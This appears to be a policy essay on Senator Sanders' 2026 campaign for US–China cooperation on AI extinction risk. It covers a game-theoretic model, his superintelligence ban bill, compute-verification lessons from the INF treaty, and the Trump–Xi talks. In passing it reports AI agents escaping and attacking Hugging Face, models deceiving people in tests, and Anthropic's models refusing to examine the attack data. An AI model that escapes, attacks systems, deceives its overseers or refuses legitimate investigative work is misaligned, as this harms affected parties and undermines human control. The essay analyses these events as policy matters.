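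China has made at least one agreement on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Neither country had to give up anything it obviously wanted, so the agreement is a poor guide to whether China would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese specialists take loss of control over AI seriously. Three American researchers and policy practitioners visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April 2026 to discuss the risk, and concluded in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured dialogue. If Chinese leaders share that concern, they have less reason to cheat on an agreement, but specialists' opinions don't reliably indicate what Xi would do.

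Krueger replied that nobody has tried. He calls the belief that China would carry on regardless part of a "myth of inevitability", and named his nonprofit Evitable in response. He told the panel that the American government had plainly never gone to China, said that AI could kill everyone, and asked to work together to stop it. In the middle range of the game, asking might be enough, because each country only needs to believe that the other will hold back. Above 6, the countries also need a way to catch and punish cheating.

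Xue's proposal requires less trust. He acknowledged that the two countries are rivals but said they could find "safe zones" where their interests coincide, such as common safety standards and protocols. In these areas *G* should be close to zero, so neither side has much to gain by cheating. They still overlap somewhat with military competition, because a method that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful to an army.

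He was less convincing when he called the race an "inaccurate narrative". He said a disruptive innovation could overturn the present ranking, and that companies everywhere are really competing to make the best safe and reliable model. But a country that could suddenly lose its lead has more reason to race, and it is convenient for a country that is behind to say there is no race.

#### Is American leadership the safeguard?

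Treasury Secretary Bessent, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, said before the panel that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* supports this view, arguing that international rules tend to follow power, so if America gave up its lead it would also give up its influence over how other countries use AI.

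People who worry that AI could cause extinction sometimes also think it matters which country leads in developing it. Some of the most worried researchers work at Anthropic, but Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that the country that leads in AI "will shape the 21st-century global order".

This argument changes the risks in the game as well as the prize. Suppose an American company with no close rival would take its time, so that America racing alone carried a 3% risk instead of 8%. America would then prefer racing alone to mutual restraint whenever *G* was above 1, and Sanders' plan would look much worse. The Oxford model gives this some support, because when all teams know each other's abilities in that model, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead.

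The evidence from 2026 is mostly against relying on a leading developer to keep AI safe. The most serious escape so far happened at a leading American company, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI responded by pausing model testing for two weeks and slowing its most advanced work, according to The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, so a leader can sometimes slow down to be careful. But being careful is not enough if nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

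America's lead in AI can also be a reason to talk to China. In May Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He said such talks were possible "because we are in the lead", as quoted in Breaking The News' *Bessent* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Axios that America should talk to China "from a position of strength". People who hold this view disagree with Sanders more about tactics and timing than about whether the countries should cooperate. Sanders told his critics that if Trump and Xi can sit down together, scientists can too. That answers those who object to any talks, but not Warner, who objected to slowing down.

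#### Did the guests serve Beijing's interests?

Much of the criticism was about Xue and Zeng. Fox News pointed out that Xue chairs a committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng has described himself as "highly involved in policymaking". Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina complained that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, while Sanders wanted to "hand them a seat at the table". In *Bernie the Dupe*, Butler called Sanders China's "useful AI idiot". Before the panel met, Crawford said Sanders was a communist and "a threat to national security" (quoted in Crooks and Liars, 2026).

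Both guests do have official roles, and Sanders read out their committee posts when he introduced them. Those roles are relevant to how far an audience should trust them, because if China would benefit from an American slowdown, its advisers have a motive to exaggerate the danger. But their motives don't change the risks or the prize in the game. The two men were also less alarming than the other half of the panel.

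The panel was easy on China in other ways. Xue said China's regulatory system had "weaknesses and problems here and there", and nobody asked what they were. A reader who commented on the transcript pointed out that nobody mentioned the danger of a ruling elite using AI to make its power permanent. Many of Sanders' critics consider that the main danger, and a panel with two advisers to the Chinese government was a good opportunity to ask about it.

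Official ties are useful for answering Sanders' question of whether the two countries could work together. People who advise Beijing should have a better idea than independent scientists of what it might accept, even though they cannot commit it to anything.

Some of the critics have financial interests too. NonZero reports that Nathan Leamer, who circulated attacks on the panel, runs a group backed by a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen's firm and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. These donors could all lose money if governments slowed AI down. As with the Chinese guests, such interests are a reason to check the critics' arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

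#### Is the danger overstated?

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders' concerns about AI but thought they were "overstated". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has written that the biggest risk is George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. He thinks the remedies safety campaigners favour would concentrate power in governments and bring about the surveillance state the campaigners say they oppose.

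If they are right and the true risk is 1% or less, even a modest advantage is worth racing for. The game also leaves out Sacks' fear that the means of holding back could be harmful too. However, Sanders quoted a since-deleted post in which Sacks called AGI "a potential successor species", which is hard to reconcile with thinking the danger is negligible.

The claim that the danger of AI is overstated is hard to reconcile with the claim that China could use it to dominate the world, because both depend on how powerful AI will become. Someone can consistently hold both by arguing that AI will be immensely powerful but easy to control. That argument needs separate support, since competition with China doesn't show that AI will be easy to control.

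### How far ahead the United States is

Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee in April, cited a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. With a lead of that size, the United States could probably pause for three months and stay ahead even if China did not pause too, but probably not for two years.

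If Chinese companies advance partly by distilling American models, as Crawford and Mast say, an American pause would slow them too, which weakens Warner's objection. But Crawford also warned that leading companies might soon build AI that improves itself (House Intelligence Committee, *Crawford*, 2025), and if they did, a lead of seven months might be decisive. Chinese models are already good enough for demanding work. The Daily Wire reports that researchers investigating the attack on Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, after Anthropic's models refused to examine the data.

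The game changes if one country is ahead. Suppose the risk is 9% if only America races and 5% if only China does, because China has further to go, and the other numbers stay the same. With *G* at 4, America does better by holding back whether or not China races, and China does better by racing whether or not America does. America then slows down and China doesn't, which is the outcome Warner fears. But America still gets −9, slightly better than the −10 it would get if both raced, because its restraint halves the risk.

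If America slows down alone, China gets −1, which is better than the −2 it gets if both hold back. So the critics have some reason to suspect that Beijing would like America to slow down alone. If *G* rises to 6, America will hold back only if China does, but China will still race, so both will race. The experiment also found that the country that is behind is harder to persuade.

American AI companies also compete with one another. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that their executives often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from their American rivals. An American law could restrain all of these companies at once without waiting for China to agree. Chinese companies would still be racing, but in the version of the game above, the law would remove half of the risk.

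Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2023 that conversations in Washington usually begin with the government wanting to damage technology companies. He said that once China comes up, it becomes "a completely different conversation" and officials want American companies to win (Fortune, 2023). Tegmark similarly told NonZero that companies have found they can avoid regulation just by saying "But China!"

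At the panel, Sanders asked Tegmark about the claim that laws to protect children from chatbots would make America lose the race with China. Tegmark replied that legalising "this kind of evil for profit, because China" made no sense. A ban on chatbots that pose as girlfriends to ten-year-olds would not slow America in a race to superintelligence, so it would be worth having whatever China did. The same is true of any safety rule that doesn't slow the most advanced work. But the rules that matter most for preventing extinction probably would slow that work, so the race with China is a real objection to them.

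## The cooperation Sanders proposed and what governments did

A government could accept every premise of Sanders' argument, including the 10% figure, and still not know what to ask of the other side, because "cooperation" can mean anything from a seminar to a worldwide ban. The main options differ in how much each country gives up and how much it has to find out about the other.

| Form | What the countries would do | What each would need to check |
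|---|---|---|
| Talks among scientists | Exchange methods for testing and controlling AI | Almost nothing |
| Redlines | Forbid certain behaviour, such as an AI copying itself without permission | How the other side's systems behave |
| Common safety standards | Require similar tests before release | Whether the other side's tests are honest |
| Pause | Stop training more capable systems for a time | Whether anyone is training one |
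| Treaty banning superintelligence | Stop for good | The same, everywhere and indefinitely |

Talks are the least demanding option, but they have already failed once. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted America to lift its export controls, as Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would begin a second attempt by discussing testing methods, such as how to organise the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave before its release. He would withhold some information, including the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data, and would refuse to trade chips for safety promises.

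Scientists have already drafted redlines. In Beijing in March 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Yao and others proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. Governments would have to adopt such lines and decide what happens when a company crosses one by accident, as OpenAI did in July when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. A foreign government would probably not have noticed sooner, so redlines depend heavily on honest reporting.

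Common standards are easier to check because they cover what a company does before release. Singer compares them to crash tests for cars, but he notes that AI tests are still immature and that models change after release.

A pause needs a condition for ending it, and a permanent ban needs a definition of what it forbids. Both would slow the most advanced AI work, so competition between countries and the downsides of delay are problems for both.

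### What Sanders asked for

Sanders' statement of 11 May covered most of this range in three points. He wanted Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop redlines, to ensure that AI models are "safe and effective", and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. He did not ask for a pause. The first point is specific enough to carry out. The second borrows the standard that American regulators apply to medicines, but Sanders didn't say who would test the models or which tests they would have to pass.

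Sanders asked for a pause on 10 August, in a letter to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg. Sanders (2026) quoted promises from each company. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its safety procedures could not keep up, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI had each said they would stop development at a "critical" level of risk or capability if they lacked adequate safeguards. "That moment is here," he wrote. But the companies had each promised to stop based on their own judgment, and he did not show that any of them had reached its threshold. He also didn't say how long the pause should last. The letter went only to three American companies, so it did not involve cooperation between countries.

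Two of the three soon slowed down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that in September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Altman cut back OpenAI's development. The letter may have added some pressure, but by then both companies' own models had escaped, which was a more obvious reason to slow down.

#### The September bill

Sanders had ended the letter by promising that the Senate would act if the companies didn't. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September. It has four main parts:

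- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution
- a policy of seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

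The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only equals people at many tasks would therefore qualify. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, Axios reported. Read literally, the summary could outlaw products already on sale, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave a narrower definition, in which the system must exceed human ability. Either the sponsors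 raised the threshold or the reporter simplified the definition.

The bill would also ban what its sponsors call precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Regulators could test for these, so they are more useful than a comparison with human intelligence. But the deception criterion is awkward because current models already sometimes deceive people in tests.

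Sanders' argument for the bill doesn't quite match its terms. He wrote in a September op-ed for Fox News, *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI* (2026), that the pause "must be international in scope". The bill would impose it on American companies at once and instruct diplomats to seek agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Sanders and Casar could have met the objection by making the pause depend on China doing the same, but that would have let Beijing block an American safety law by refusing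 to pause.

The bill is still in committee. Even if the new Democratic majorities pass it next year, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev

On 14 September a reporter asked Sanders who would make either country stick to a deal. He replied that Reagan and Gorbachev hadn't trusted each other either but had still reached major nuclear agreements, according to TMZ's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on A.I. Superintelligence* (2026). In an interview the next day, he said the potential danger of AI was "probably greater" than that of nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons* (2026).

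He is right that the two leaders managed without trust. They could do so because each side was able to verify what the other was doing.

#### How the missile treaty worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their locations, and kept it up to date. Inspectors visited the listed sites to count what was there and watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. For 13 years they could return at short notice. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

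The negotiators had chosen to restrict missiles, which inspectors could count. Missiles are large and need launchers and bases that satellites can photograph. Nuclear warheads are small and easy to hide, and the treaty let both sides keep the warheads' nuclear material.

One factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, needed extra monitoring because it had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived near the factory, watched its gate around the clock and could X-ray missile containers as they left.

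#### What inspectors could count in AI

The specialised chips used for AI can also be counted. Companies train their most advanced models on tens of thousands of them or more, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Few factories can make the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. A finished model is harder to count, as a warhead is, because it is a computer file that someone can copy and carry away.

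Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a similar treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that a coalition led by the United States and China monitor every computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The coalition would also ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated number used to train GPT-4.

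An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that speed, 10²⁴ operations would occupy one chip for about 29,000 days. Dividing the work among more chips gives these times, with a run a thousand times larger for comparison:

| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |

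Somebody with a few hidden chips is therefore not much of a threat at present. A data centre that everyone knows about is a harder case. The owner of one with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit overnight, and from outside it would look much as it does when it is answering customers' questions. Inspectors at Votkinsk faced a similar problem and could use X-rays, but an X-ray of a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing. A much larger run would at least give inspectors months to notice it.

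*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, examines how inspectors might tell the difference. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. The researchers were hopeful about what states could eventually verify, but most of the technology had yet to be built or properly tested.

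Verification would also get harder with time. A missile's range stays the same, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a training run that now takes nine and a half months on 100,000 chips would take 36 days on the same chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some research, including work on more efficient training. Inspectors would find this research far harder to police than a building full of chips, because much of it consists of people thinking and running small experiments.

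How quickly inspectors must catch cheating depends on how much a head start is worth. In the repeated version of the two-country game, a country that cheats gains 4 units in each year the cheating stays hidden and loses 8 in each year after its rival finds out. Over ten years, it gains nothing overall if the rival finds out within six years and eight months, which gives inspectors plenty of time. But if one year's lead in AI were enough to win outright, inspectors would have to catch the cheating within the year.

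#### Where the comparison breaks down

The missile treaty covered only about 4% of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. A government that secretly kept a few dozen banned missiles would have gained little, because it legally had thousands of other weapons. If superintelligence is as powerful as Sanders fears, a government that secretly built it might gain a great deal, or destroy itself along with everyone else.

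The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less comforting precedent. It covered a technology that, like AI, has many peaceful uses and doesn't need missile bases. The convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme.

Sanders' opponents can also cite Reagan, who opposed a freeze on nuclear weapons and put new missiles in Europe in 1983, four years before he signed the treaty. Gorbachev tried stopping first. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987. The example doesn't prove that an American pause on AI would fail to persuade China, but Sanders needs a better reason than the Cold War to think it would succeed.

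The negotiations were also slow. They began in 1981, broke down for more than a year and took six years in all. If Krueger is right that superintelligence is about five years away, an AI treaty that took as long would come too late.

None of this rules out an agreement. The example of Reagan and Gorbachev is a good reply to people who say rivals can never make a deal, but it does little to answer the reporter's question about who would enforce this one.

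### What Trump and Xi agreed

#### Beijing, May

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, about two weeks after Sanders' panel. Trump left saying they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and the following Tuesday China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. They signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

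Bessent said America's lead made the talks possible, and he did not think they would be happening if China were equally far ahead. He may be right about Washington, which is readier to discuss limits when it can set the terms. But China agreed to talk while it was behind, so being ahead can't be a condition for both sides. His view is also a reason to hurry, since America's lead may not last.

#### Washington, September

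Xi came to Washington in late September. Two days before the talks began, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due in November, and a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They did not agree to any inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump uses that term for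 AI in general, so anyone asking the two governments to ban superintelligence will have to distinguish it from existing AI such as chatbots.

A quick warning through the incident channel could stop a crisis from growing. Without one, if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an American operation. But the White House can't warn anyone about an incident the company hasn't noticed. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

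#### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Under the terms Bessent described, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would technically be involved.

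The two governments also described the meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific safety mechanism. On the same trip, Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

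No negotiation on AI is under way comparable to the arms talks of 1985, which weakens any comparison between Shenzhen and that year's Geneva summit. Negotiators were already working on limits to particular weapons when Reagan and Gorbachev declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration was not binding, but the missile treaty followed two years later. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Bessent's stated priorities are about trade.

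### The United Nations

The UN's process is broader and started earlier. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, but it can't tell governments what to do. Its remit excludes military AI, the only use of AI on which Trump and Xi have announced a common principle.

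In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could still help with Sanders' first premise by giving governments an assessment of the danger that doesn't depend on a few famous scientists. It can't do much for his fourth, because an agreement to restrain the most advanced AI would need the United States, which has the leading companies and opposed even the panel.

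In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI. The council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it can't force either country into an agreement.

### Whether any of this came from Sanders

There is no good evidence that Sanders' argument produced any of these agreements. On 11 May he welcomed the news that the two countries were already planning to discuss AI that week. The administration had also shown no wish to follow him, since Bessent had criticised the panel before it met.

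New AI models are a better explanation for Washington's change of attitude. The New York Times, as cited by the Center for AI Safety, attributed the change to Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to speed up complex cyberattacks. This fits Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, which reflects a worry about people misusing AI that a government could share even if it put the chance of extinction at zero.

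Chinese officials had used Xi's phrase about human control, which sounds closer to Sanders, long before the panel. The expert committee that Xue chairs included nearly the same words in a set of ethical norms in 2021. If anyone on the panel influenced Xi's language, it was probably Xue, through that earlier work in Beijing.

Sanders' influence is easier to see in Congress. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, and some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. But he and Casar argued for it mostly by citing the summer's escapes and the companies' broken promises, and their September announcement didn't estimate the probability of extinction.

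One item on the American agenda for the November talks was close to the second of Sanders' three points. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But Singer had also proposed talks on testing in May, and his proposal did not involve a ban.
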